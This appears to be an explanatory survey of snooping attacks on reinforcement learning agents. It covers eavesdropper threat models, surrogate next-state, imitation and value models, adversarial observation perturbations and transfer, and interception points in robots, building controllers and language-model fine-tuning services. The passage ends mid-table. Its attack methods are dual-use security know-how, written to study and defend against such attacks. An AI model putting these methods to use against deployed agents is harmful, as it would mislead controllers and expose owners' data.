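# Snooping attacks on reinforcement learning agents: what an eavesdropper can learn from observations, actions and rewards

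## What passes between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In a snooping attack, an eavesdropper records signals that pass between the agent and its environment and trains models on them. These models can then help to mislead the agent or to infer something its owner wanted to keep secret.

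*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) introduced the term "snooping attack" and illustrated it with a vehicle that carries a camera. The vehicle sends its images over a wireless network to a remote server. A trained agent on the server chooses a steering command for each image, and the server returns it over a separate channel. Rewards may come from another source. An eavesdropper within range might intercept all of this traffic, or only part of it if the owner has encrypted some channels. By recording for long enough, the eavesdropper can collect images, perhaps with the steering command that followed each one, and use them to train a model.

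The vehicle is a hypothetical example; Inkawhich and colleagues ran their experiments on Atari video games. In the example, the adversary can also alter the images before they reach the agent, which the word "snooping" doesn't suggest. An adversary who only eavesdrops may be able to steal a secret but cannot steer the vehicle off the road.

### The loop and its formulas

At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and the next observation. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* proposes that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to these three signals, though it adds that the scheme may not suit every problem.

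The same chapter places whatever the agent cannot change at will in the environment, even a robot's own motors and sensors. In the vehicle example, the agent is only the program on the server, and the camera, wheels and road are all part of the environment. Agent and environment therefore exchange signals over a radio link, which an eavesdropper can overhear. If the whole controller were on one chip inside the vehicle, an eavesdropper would first have to get into the machine.

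An observation may leave out relevant information. A still image from the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues dealt with this in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) by giving their agent the last four frames together. An observation that contains everything about the past that bears on the future is called a *state*, and the mathematics below assumes that the agent observes states.

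The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five elements:

- S, the set of states;
- A, the set of actions;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ (these probabilities are the environment dynamics);
- R(s, a, s′), the reward function, which gives the reward for that transition;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

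The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

The agent's rule of behaviour is its *policy*, π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A policy may also be deterministic and pick one action per state. To compare policies one needs a measure of success over time, and the usual measure is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones discounted:

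Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

The return differs from run to run if the environment or the policy involves chance. The *value function* averages over that chance. It gives the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π:

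Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

A close relative, the action value Qπ(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Since the return at one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return at the following step, values obey the same recursion, known as the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The equation relates the policy, dynamics, rewards and values. Much of what an eavesdropper can infer comes from using some of these to constrain the others.

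Two learning methods recur in the experiments on snooping. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues learns to estimate the action value of each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns the policy directly and discourages large changes to it in any one update. Both methods use neural networks and need rewards only for learning. After training, the agent can act on observations alone, so a deployed system may send no rewards for an eavesdropper to intercept.

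### A robot in a corridor

For example, a delivery robot works in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and moves left or right at each step. It receives a reward of 10 for entering cell 4, which ends the episode, and −1 for any other move. A wall closes the left end, so moving left in cell 1 leaves the robot where it was and still gives a reward of −1. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot observes its cell number, which here is the full state.

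Suppose the policy is always to move right. Nothing in this corridor is random, so by the Bellman equation a cell's value is the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell, and we can calculate the values backwards from the end. The terminal cell has value 0 because no reward follows it.

- Cell 3: 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
- Cell 2: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
- Cell 1: −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2

Adding up the discounted rewards of a run from cell 1 gives the same answer: −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

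A cell's value also depends on the robot's policy. A robot that always moves left never reaches cell 4 and receives a reward of −1 at every step, so under that policy every cell has a value of −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10. The action values below show how much a single wrong move reduces the total discounted reward of a robot that otherwise always moves right.

| Cell | Move right | Move left once, then always right | Cost of the mistake |
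|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.58 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.58 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Moving right is better in every cell, so the optimal policy is to always move right. A DQN that had learned these numbers correctly would follow it.

An eavesdropper with access to all three signals would record a run from cell 1 as (cell 1, right, −1), (cell 2, right, −1), (cell 3, right, 10). This covers the whole run, but because the robot never moves left, recording more runs will not reveal what a left move does or what reward it brings.

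### Adversarial perturbations and transfer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an observation, chosen to make the agent act badly. Neural networks are vulnerable to this because an attacker who has the network can calculate, for each pixel of an image, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would weaken the network's preference for its current action. The attacker then shifts every pixel in the harmful direction by at most ε, a limit that keeps the altered image close to the original. Each shift has almost no effect by itself, but the effects add up across the 28,224 pixel values that an Atari agent of the usual design takes in at a time.

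Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, first tried this on agents that had finished training. They used four Atari games and three learning algorithms, including DQN. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more, which makes the networks look very fragile. But storing the picture in the ordinary 8-bit format erases a change that small. This limits what the result implies for the camera vehicle, because an attacker who had to write the change into an 8-bit image would need a larger ε. Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the changes on a few pixels. In one Pong example, the changes formed a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

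The perturbation changes what the agent receives but not the world itself. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) states that the agent acts on the altered observation while the physical state continues to evolve from its true value. The perturbation does harm by changing the agent's action, and the amount of harm depends on when this happens. If the corridor robot steered by camera, a perturbation that turned a single move right into a move left would reduce its return by 1.62 in cell 1 and by 3.8 in cell 3. A perturbation that did so at every step would lower the value of cell 1 from 6.2 to −10.

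The calculation just described requires the agent's network, which an outsider rarely has. But a perturbation computed on one model often fools another model trained for the same task, a property called *transfer*. The attacker can therefore train a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on that, and apply it to the target agent. Huang and colleagues found that attacks weakened as the attacker knew less. Perturbations computed on the target's own network did the most damage, followed by those from a second agent trained with the same algorithm, then those from an agent trained with a different algorithm. In most games, even this last group lowered scores considerably.

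Researchers only partly understand why perturbations transfer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points to studies in which different models learned overlapping decision boundaries, meaning that they switch between answers at similar inputs. In snooping, an eavesdropper may only be able to train a surrogate that does a different task from the target, such as predicting the next image, and it is still unclear how different the surrogate can be before transfer fails.

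### What kind of access the attacker has

Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can use it to compute perturbations directly. NIST regards this as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.

An attacker with *query access* cannot look inside the model but can submit inputs they choose and read the outputs, as a customer of a cloud service can. Choosing the inputs lets the attacker alter an image slightly, see whether the answer changes, and use the result to guide the next change until an input fools the model. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

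An eavesdropper who *only listens* cannot choose the situations the agent faces. They see how it responds to whatever comes up in normal operation, but cannot test what the corridor robot would do if its camera showed something odd. Inkawhich and colleagues also rule out access to the target's environment, so the eavesdropper cannot train a second agent on the same task, which would be the most obvious surrogate. The eavesdropper must therefore learn from the recording, and the kind of model they can train depends on which signals it contains. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) points out that copying a policy by imitation requires pairs of observations and actions, so observations alone are not enough.

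Writers use the label "black-box" for three kinds of attacker with different abilities. The black-box attackers of Huang and colleagues could train their own agents in the target's game, and NIST's black-box attacker may send queries. An eavesdropper can do neither. Success under one set of assumptions is therefore weak evidence about another.

### Reading a signal and changing it

*Confidentiality* concerns who can read a signal, and *integrity* concerns who can change it. (NIST notes that researchers on attacks against machine learning tend to use "privacy" for what is called "confidentiality" in traditional computer security.) An eavesdropper who records the vehicle's images breaches only their confidentiality, while an attacker who alters them on the way to the server without reading them breaches only their integrity. Andam and colleagues compare an attacker who reads observations before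 altering them to a man in the middle of a conversation, and one who alters them without reading them to someone who sends false signals to a GPS receiver. The distinction applies to rewards too. In a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who flips a self-driving car's reward from +1 to −1, which corrupts what the car learns. Someone who only reads the +1 doesn't affect the car's learning but gains a clue to what its owner is training it to do.

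## What is the eavesdropper assumed to see and do?

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Inkawhich and colleagues define four threat models for snooping. In all four, the eavesdropper sees the agent's observations, which the paper calls "states", so every name begins with S. The name also includes an R if the eavesdropper sees rewards and an A if it sees actions. The table shows what each eavesdropper would record during one run of the corridor robot.

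| Threat model | Signals overheard | Recording of one run |
|---|---|---|
| S | Observations | Cells 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| SR | Observations and rewards | Cells 1, 2, 3, 4; rewards −1, −1, 10 |
| SA | Observations and actions | Cells 1, 2, 3, 4; right, right, right |
| SRA | All three | Cells 1, 2, 3, 4; right, right, right; rewards −1, −1, 10 |

Under S, the eavesdropper doesn't know what the robot can do or what it is for. The robot may have two possible actions or twenty. The run ended in cell 4, but that could have been a delivery or a crash. Under SR, the reward of 10 suggests a delivery, though the robot's actions are still unknown. Under SA, the eavesdropper can match each action to the movement that followed it, but can't tell whether the run went well. The robot never moves left in this run, so even an SRA eavesdropper would not learn that it can.

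S gives the eavesdropper the least information and SRA the most. SR and SA can't be ranked against each other, because SR adds rewards to the observations and SA adds actions. The signals also determine which surrogate models the eavesdropper can train. Observations alone are enough to train a next-state model, which predicts the next observation. An imitation model, which predicts the agent's next action, also requires recorded actions, and a value model, which predicts future reward, also requires recorded rewards. An SRA eavesdropper can train all three and combine them to choose when a perturbation would do the most harm.

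An eavesdropper may be able to infer a signal it doesn't receive. Atari games display the score on the screen, so a person looking through the recorded frames could easily tell winning from losing, although Inkawhich and colleagues assume that an adversary cannot explicitly do so without the reward signal. Under S, the eavesdropper still lacks a reward for each step in a form that can train a value model.

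### Why the eavesdropper cannot train a second agent

Inkawhich and colleagues rule out the kind of surrogate agent that Huang and colleagues trained because, they argue, training one requires unlimited access to the target's environment. They call that assumption "rather unrealistic".

An attacker can copy an ordinary image classifier by collecting similar pictures and training on them. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, has no fixed set of examples, because each new observation depends on the current state and the agent's last action. A second agent would have to try actions and experience their consequences, which an eavesdropper can't do with a recording.

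Anyone can obtain the Atari games used in the experiments, so Inkawhich and colleagues imposed this restriction on themselves to represent a private environment. They trained baseline agents in the targets' own games only to provide a strong attack to compare with the eavesdropper's.

How well the restriction fits a real target depends on how private the target's environment is. An outsider can't practise in a company's warehouse, but could perhaps build or download a simulator of a similar one. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* assumes an attacker like this, who has recordings of the task and trains in a matching environment, where they can try actions and see the task rewards. All four snooping models exclude such an attacker, even though the attacker never queries the target. The models therefore understate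 what a well-equipped outsider could do against a robot whose task is easy to simulate.

### Recording and interfering

According to the abstract of Inkawhich and colleagues' paper, the adversary "can only eavesdrop on the action and reward signals". It never changes those two signals, but it can still alter each observation before the agent receives it, as in the vehicle example.

The attack has a passive stage and an active stage. In the passive stage, the eavesdropper records signals and trains surrogate models on them. The training can be done on the eavesdropper's own computers without time pressure, and this stage doesn't change the agent's behaviour. In the active stage, the eavesdropper receives each new observation, uses a surrogate to compute a perturbation, and delivers the altered observation in time for the agent's next decision.

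The passive stage may take a long time. Inkawhich and colleagues collected 100,000 examples from the trained agent's play, trained on them for 30 passes in batches of 64, then repeated the process with new examples for up to 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration is one batch, they used about 5.3 million examples. At 15 decisions per second, a common rate for Atari agents, an eavesdropper would need to listen for about four days without missing anything. Other attacks need much less data, and Andam and colleagues found that observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough for their attack on cooperating agents.

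In the active stage, the attacker already has the surrogates and needs live access only to observations. Even the method for choosing the best moments to attack under SRA works from the current observation. An attacker who had already recorded all three signals could therefore still use the resulting models after the owner encrypted the action and reward channels. If the owner protected the observations against alteration, the recordings would no longer help the attacker mislead the agent.

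Replacing a message in time is much harder than receiving a copy, especially over radio. Research on these attacks tends to assume that the adversary can do it. Andam and colleagues say explicitly that they study how to construct perturbations, not how an adversary becomes able to insert them.

An attacker who could rewrite the commands sent to the corridor robot would not need to perturb its observations or build a surrogate model, because they could replace "right" with "left" directly. Perturbing observations makes more sense if the attacker can reach the sensors but not the command channel, or wants to hide the cause of the failure. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) gives the second reason. After a small perturbation, the owner sees plausible measurements and a controller that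 seems to have made a bad choice on its own.

Some harms require only the passive stage. The eavesdropper doesn't need to alter any messages, so these harms are possible in many more situations than an attack on the agent's behaviour. The observations themselves may be sensitive. For example, Lei and colleagues warn that systems for adjusting a patient's medicine may transmit health data unencrypted. The eavesdropper may also infer something that no single message contains, such as the layout of the agent's surroundings or its policy, which may have been expensive to develop. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a robot's route across a grid allows an attacker to work out where the obstacles are. An eavesdropper may be able to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour, which would expose the owner's aims.

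### Where observations and actions travel

Large neural networks can be too demanding for a robot's own computer, and one solution is to run them on a server. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes this arrangement for a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A program on the robot sends an observation to the server and receives an "action chunk", a short sequence of actions to carry out in order. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes similar arrangements in the software packages openpi and LeRobot. It also cites a model of network delays in which a nearby server, reached over WiFi, could outperform the robot's own computer.

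In the vehicle example, images and steering commands travelled on separate channels, so an eavesdropper might intercept only one. In these robot systems, observations and actions can share a connection. The openpi adapter in the *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026) sends both over a single WebSocket, a two-way network connection that may or may not be encrypted. Anyone who could read its contents would see both, so SA describes this eavesdropper better than S.

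The same connection may carry information that the eavesdropper lacks in the snooping models. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* explains that the server sends the action chunk length and action field names when a robot connects. In *Pixel* (2026), a system for mobile robots that handle objects, a robot using a remote server sends an ordinary-language instruction with its camera data. An instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" would reveal the robot's goal without any reward signal.

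The recording may have gaps, though. Inkawhich and colleagues give their eavesdropper an observation for every action. According to *SmolVLA*, a robot typically carries out a whole chunk of actions before it sends another observation, so the eavesdropper would see several actions for each image. Other robots send nothing at all. In the reported tests of *Pixel*, the policy ran on the robot's own laptop, so an eavesdropper would have had to break into the laptop. Developers also train many robot policies of this kind on human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. These systems are evidence about where the signals travel, but not about how well a snooping attack would work.

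An eavesdropper might also intercept data in an industrial control system. Broda-Milian and colleagues simulated a controller that charges and discharges a building's battery based on 31 inputs, including weather forecasts, electricity prices and the building's consumption. In real installations, sensors may send such measurements over Modbus or DNP3, two communication protocols. Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that both allow an attacker on the local network to capture and change data in transit. This access is close to what the snooping models assume, although the simulated experiments did not involve intercepting data.

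An attacker might be able to steal the data from a log instead of recording it from the network. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained their surrogate on historical observations and actions, which an owner may well keep in a log. The theft could also be harmful in itself, since a record of a home's electricity use can suggest when its residents are out.

Recommender systems, which Lei and colleagues list among the applications of reinforcement learning, expose different signals. The agent's action is the item it recommends, which has to reach the user's device. Its observation may be a long history of the user's behaviour, held on the company's servers. An eavesdropper on the user's connection might therefore see the actions and the latest clicks but not the full observation. In all four snooping models the eavesdropper sees every observation, so none of them fits this case.

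### Where rewards travel

In *SmolVLA*, the robot sends observations and the server returns actions. Neither sends rewards, because a trained policy can act without them. Many rewards exist only during training, and even then they may never leave one machine. If the corridor robot learned in a simulator, its rewards would be numbers passed between parts of a program.

This is a problem for SR and SRA. Inkawhich and colleagues recorded rewards while a fully trained agent played, which was easy because the game simulator kept producing them. The owner of a real agent has little reason to transmit rewards after training, unless the agent continues to learn or someone is monitoring its performance. An eavesdropper could listen during training instead, but the policy would keep changing, so a value model trained on that recording would partly reflect the performance of earlier, worse versions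 of the agent.

Sometimes a transmitted signal reveals most of the reward. A recommender's reward may be clicks or watch time, which the user's device has to report to the company. The battery controller's task was to reduce energy use, and one of its inputs is the building's net consumption. In such cases, an eavesdropper who guessed the owner's aim could estimate the rewards without intercepting them. The guess could still be wrong in important ways, because the owner may have combined several aims or added penalties that don't show up in the intercepted signals.

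None of the work described here reports a real interception of a reward signal. The reason to take SR and SRA seriously is therefore that some systems could send rewards over a network. The clearest examples come from language model training.

### Tool calls and grader scores in language-model training

A language-model agent can act by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Each tool call is an action, and the tool's output becomes part of the next observation. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the agent's work, and the score is the reward.

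OpenEnv is a framework for connecting agents to environments. In *Concepts*, Hugging Face's guide to OpenEnv, an agent sends actions over a network to an environment server, which computes the reward and returns it. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the observation and the reward are fields of the same response, so anyone who could read the whole exchange would have SRA access.

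Eavesdropping would not be easy in every setup. Hugging Face also explains how to run the environment on the developer's own computer, and its example of a remote address uses HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic. But some remote environments may be open to the public. An adversary would have no need to eavesdrop on those, because they could train a baseline agent there, which the snooping models rule out.

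OpenAI has offered a service in which the signals cross between two organisations. *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, by Zi and Hang, describes how a customer can train one of OpenAI's models to use the customer's own tools. During training, the model calls these tools at network addresses the customer provides, and OpenAI can send the finished work to the customer's grader for a score. In its account of a 2025 talk, the conference organiser AI Engineer describes the tool addresses as publicly hosted. Tool calls therefore travel from OpenAI to the customer, and tool outputs and scores travel back.

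An eavesdropper on this link could easily sort the traffic by attempt because, as Zi and Hang explain, every tool call and final answer from the same attempt carries the same identifier. Rewards would be sparse, however, because the service calls the grader after each completed attempt, according to AI Engineer, whereas the Atari agents could receive a reward at every step. The eavesdropper would also miss much of what the model does, because its written reasoning, which training adjusts along with its tool calls, doesn't have to leave OpenAI's servers.

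Other graders keep the score inside the training service. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an "endpoint grader", available only in a private preview, which obtains the score from a remote address, and a "Python grader", which runs the customer's scoring code inside the service with no network access. OpenAI's Python graders have no network access either, according to its *Graders*. A developer can therefore often choose whether the score crosses a network.

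OpenAI is withdrawing its version of this service. Existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. OpenEnv also sends rewards over a network when the environment is remote, so the design doesn't depend on OpenAI.

### Levels of access compared

Andam and colleagues rank access by how plausible it is, with observations alone the easiest to obtain, followed by pairs of observations and actions, and then the policy's parameters. In the robot systems, observations alone may be no easier to obtain than pairs, because anyone who can read a connection that carries both gets both. Parameters do seem the hardest to obtain, but Broda-Milian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could steal them from a backup server or through an employee.

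Attackers with query access can probe the agent directly or train a surrogate, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes.

White-box attackers know different things in different papers. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), the attacker has the weights of the network that the agent uses to predict its environment. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for an attacker who knows the global state and the agents' algorithms.

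The table lists what each kind of attacker knows. To mislead the agent, all of them must also be able to alter its observations.

| Access | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks | What guides the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Recorded observations | Actions, the number of possible actions, rewards | Next-state model |
| SR | Recorded observations and rewards | Actions and the number of possible actions | Value model or next-state model |
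| SA | Recorded observations and actions | Rewards; any action the agent never takes | Imitation model or next-state model |
| SRA | Recordings of all three signals | Results of actions the agent never takes | Any of the three surrogates, with a choice of moments |
| Query access | The agent's responses to inputs the attacker chooses | The agent's parameters | Repeated tests, or a surrogate trained on the responses |
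| Recorded demonstrations, as in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* | Observations and actions from safe runs, plus a matching environment with task rewards | The agent's parameters, its responses to chosen inputs, the true safety rules | A surrogate policy combined with learned models of the dynamics and of what is unsafe |
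| White-box | Usually the agent's architecture and parameters | Little about the agent itself | The agent's own network |

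## How can the eavesdropper learn the environment's dynamics?

An eavesdropper who intercepts only observations can still train a next-state model, because each recorded observation is followed by the one the model should predict. Inkawhich and colleagues trained neural networks this way to predict the next frame of an Atari game.

During training, the eavesdropper adjusts the network f to reduce its average squared error over the N steps of the recording:

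L = (1/N) Σₜ ‖f(sₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

For images, the double bars mean that the squared errors of all the pixels are added together.

### Why the model averages over the agent's choices

The environment dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), depend on the action, which this eavesdropper doesn't know. The recording shows only how often each next state follows each state while this particular agent is in control:

Pπ(s′ | s) = E over a from π of P(s′ | s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

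This is an average of the dynamics, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. A different agent in the same environment would produce a different average.

Squared error blurs the picture further. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, even if the mean is not itself a possible outcome. Suppose the corridor robot moves right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time. From cell 2 it reaches cell 3 or cell 1, so the best prediction is

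0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

There is no cell 2.8. Yet this prediction has an expected squared error of 0.36, whereas always predicting cell 3 would give 0.4.

If the observations were camera images, the network would average each pixel separately. The ideal prediction would then show the robot at 90% strength in cell 3 and at 10% strength in cell 1. An eavesdropper could instead train a network to output a probability for each next cell, which would avoid this averaging. But the probabilities would still not show why the robot sometimes ends up in cell 1.

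### How movement on screen encodes the policy

This averaging partly helps an attacker who wants to mislead the agent. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, so the paddle's movement between frames shows which action the agent took. To predict that movement, the network has to learn something about how the agent responds to the ball. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore describe the next-state model as learning an encoding of the policy. They expect the model to rely on some of the same features as the agent, an overlap that is necessary for a perturbation to transfer.

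The encoding is noisy when objects the agent does not control also move. In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine among fish, and the network must predict the fish as well. Breakout has less of this noise. Inkawhich and colleagues call its dynamics deterministic and say that the current frame exactly predicts the next. Exact prediction also requires the agent's choice to be predictable, since the paddle could move in either direction from the same ball position.

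### What overheard actions add

An eavesdropper who also records actions can train an *action-conditioned* next-state model, which takes the current observation and the action as inputs. For the corridor robot in cell 2, this model can predict cell 3 after "right" and cell 1 after "left", instead of the impossible cell 2.8.

Seeing the actions also lets the eavesdropper tell whether a move the wrong way came from the robot's choice or its motor, which observations alone cannot show. The table compares the robot just described with one that always chooses right but has a faulty motor, which sends it the wrong way on 10% of its moves.

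| In cell 2 | Robot with reliable motor | Robot with faulty motor |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses right | 90% of the time | Always |
| Result of choosing right | Cell 3 | Cell 3 (90%) or cell 1 (10%) |
| Next cell in the recording | Cell 3 (90%) or cell 1 (10%) | Cell 3 (90%) or cell 1 (10%) |
| Action recorded before a move to cell 1 | Left | Right |

An eavesdropper who cannot see the agent's actions may be unable to work out the environment's dynamics. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The television may be broken, or someone out of view may be using a remote control. Schur proves that recordings of a single policy, however long, generally cannot distinguish between such explanations. For example, if two next states are equally likely, there may be two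 actions that each lead reliably to a different one. Or each action may lead to a different one only 75% of the time, and to the other state 25% of the time.

With enough data, an action-conditioned model can approximate the environment's dynamics for the recorded states and actions. It can then predict what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action, provided the agent has chosen that action before. An SRA eavesdropper needs these predictions to decide when to attack.

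### Actions and places missing from the recording

If the robot passes through cell 2 a thousand times, the recording will contain about 900 right moves from there but only 100 left moves. Errors on left moves add little to the average loss, so training does less to correct them. This is a problem for an attacker because a successful perturbation makes the agent do something it would normally avoid, and the model was trained on few examples of what happens next.

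The eavesdropper can only guess what an action does if the agent never takes it. A common way to estimate dynamics is to count how often each next state followed each state and action, then add a small constant to every count so that no probability is zero. For a robot that always moves right, this method would give a left move from cell 2 an equal chance of ending in each of the four cells, purely because of the added constant. The same applies to places the agent never enters. A neural network might guess better by generalising from similar situations, but the eavesdropper couldn't check the guess.

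An eavesdropper can learn a little about actions missing from its recordings by assuming that the agent avoids them for a good reason. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for recordings of near-optimal experts and tested it on data about intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Their method assumes the reward function is known and looks for dynamics under which the expert's actions have higher values than the alternatives.

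In the corridor, suppose the eavesdropper knows the rewards and that always moving right is optimal, but has never seen a left move. Moving right from cell 2 has a value of 8. If moving left from there always led to cell 4, it would be worth 10 and the robot would have done it, so the eavesdropper can rule that out. But a left move that reached cell 4 with probability p and cell 1 otherwise would be worth 10p + 4.58(1 − p). This is below 8 for any p less than about 0.63, so all of those values fit the robot's behaviour. Benac and colleagues also note that their constraints leave infinitely many solutions, so their method estimates a probability distribution over possible dynamics.

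### Guessing the actions from observations alone

If actions usually have visible effects, an eavesdropper who intercepts only observations might try to reconstruct the agent's actions from them. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) did this with two networks. The first takes two consecutive observations and outputs a short code. The second predicts the later observation from the earlier one and the code. The code is too short to hold a whole image, so the first network must summarise what changed, and in a predictable environment the agent's action is an efficient summary of the change.

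Schmidt and Jiang tested the method on recordings of expert play in 16 video games. The codes often formed clusters that closely matched the real actions, although the networks were trained without action labels. The codes alone don't show which command each one stands for, but about 200 transitions with known actions were enough to map the codes to commands and produce a policy that outperformed one trained with PPO for four million steps. An eavesdropper who usually intercepted only observations could therefore gain a lot if the actions were briefly sent unencrypted.

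The method can fail when the eavesdropper snoops on a trained agent with a deterministic policy. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) points out that the second network can then, in principle, predict the next observation without any code, so the first network need not encode the action. A robot that always moves right has a deterministic policy, and so does a DQN agent that never acts at random.

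Lachapelle also proves that a version of the method can recover the actions if the policy is varied enough, the environment is deterministic, and each action has a different result. This is compatible with Schur's negative result, which allows for chance in the environment. Only an eavesdropper who knew that the corridor robot's motor was reliable could conclude that the robot chose every move to cell 1.

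Recordings of several agents can help when a recording of one is not enough. If identical televisions change channel at different rates in different homes, the viewers are probably responsible. Schur proves that sufficiently different policies in the same environment reveal the dynamics and the actions, though not the actions' names. The eavesdropper must know how many actions there are and which agent produced each recording. Robots that all run the same policy wouldn't help, and even different policies may not differ enough. With only two actions, as in the corridor, Schur's condition requires one robot that always moves left from a given cell and another that always moves right.

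Movement that the agent doesn't cause is a practical obstacle, even with plenty of data. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) added moving background videos, camera shake and colour changes to four simulated movement tasks. Schmidt and Jiang's method then performed poorly, because background changes can explain the difference between two images just as well as the agent's actions can. Supplying the real actions for 2.5% of the data during training improved the resulting agents' performance 4.2-fold on average, but they still scored less than half as much as agents trained with every action known.

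Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, show that unwanted information gets into the code because the second network has to predict the background too. Information about unpredictable changes there can reach that network only through the code. In one test, they replaced the robot in the later image with a different-looking robot making the same movement. The predicted image resembled the replacement, so the code had carried the robot's appearance as well as its action.

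Learning from ordinary video is still possible despite these difficulties. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a model trained only on natural videos that could plan robot movements almost as well as models trained on labelled data from the task. To control the model, however, the researchers needed known actions to train a small network that translated actions into the model's codes.

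### Recovering a floor plan from a policy

An attacker can also start with the agent's policy and work out what environment would make that policy a good one. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, started from the observation that agents can memorise their training environment. They trained a DQN agent to cross a grid to a goal, then removed all the obstacles. The agent still followed its old route around where the obstacles had been.

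Their attacker is much better equipped than an eavesdropper. It can query the policy and knows the possible states and actions, the starting conditions and the reward function, but not the environment dynamics.

Even this attacker's problem has no unique answer, because many environments can have the same optimal policy, much as many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In the corridor, for example, always moving right is optimal whether the motor is reliable or fails on a tenth of its moves. Pan and colleagues therefore gave the attacker extra information about what the environment could look like.

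For the floor plans, they used 20 random grids of 7 × 7 cells. The agent sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions and could move in four directions or stay put. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for staying put or hitting an obstacle. The attacker knew the following constraints:

- every free cell is reachable from every other;
- there is exactly one goal;
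- walls are one cell thick, so no 2 × 2 block is solid.

Without constraints, there are hundreds of trillions of ways to place walls on such a grid. Pan and colleagues searched the possibilities with a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a collection of candidate solutions by selection and recombination:

1. Generate a set of random floor plans that satisfy the constraints.
2. Find the optimal policy for each plan and count the states in which it agrees with the target policy.
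3. Keep the plans with the highest scores.
4. Fill the remaining places by combining pairs of plans. To choose each parent, draw two plans at random and take the one with the higher score.
5. Flip each cell of a new plan between wall and free space with a probability of 5%, and discard the plan if it breaks the constraints.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the generation limit, then return the plan with the highest score.

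The attacker needs the reward function for step 2 because a floor plan has no optimal policy without one. The search for a floor plan can get stuck, so Pan and colleagues ran it from eight random starts and kept the highest-scoring plan.

The attacks targeted DQN agents and agents trained with a policy-gradient method, which outputs a probability for each action. The table shows the percentage of cells that each search correctly identified as wall or free space.

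| Search method | DQN agents | Policy-gradient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 61.31% | 68.55% |
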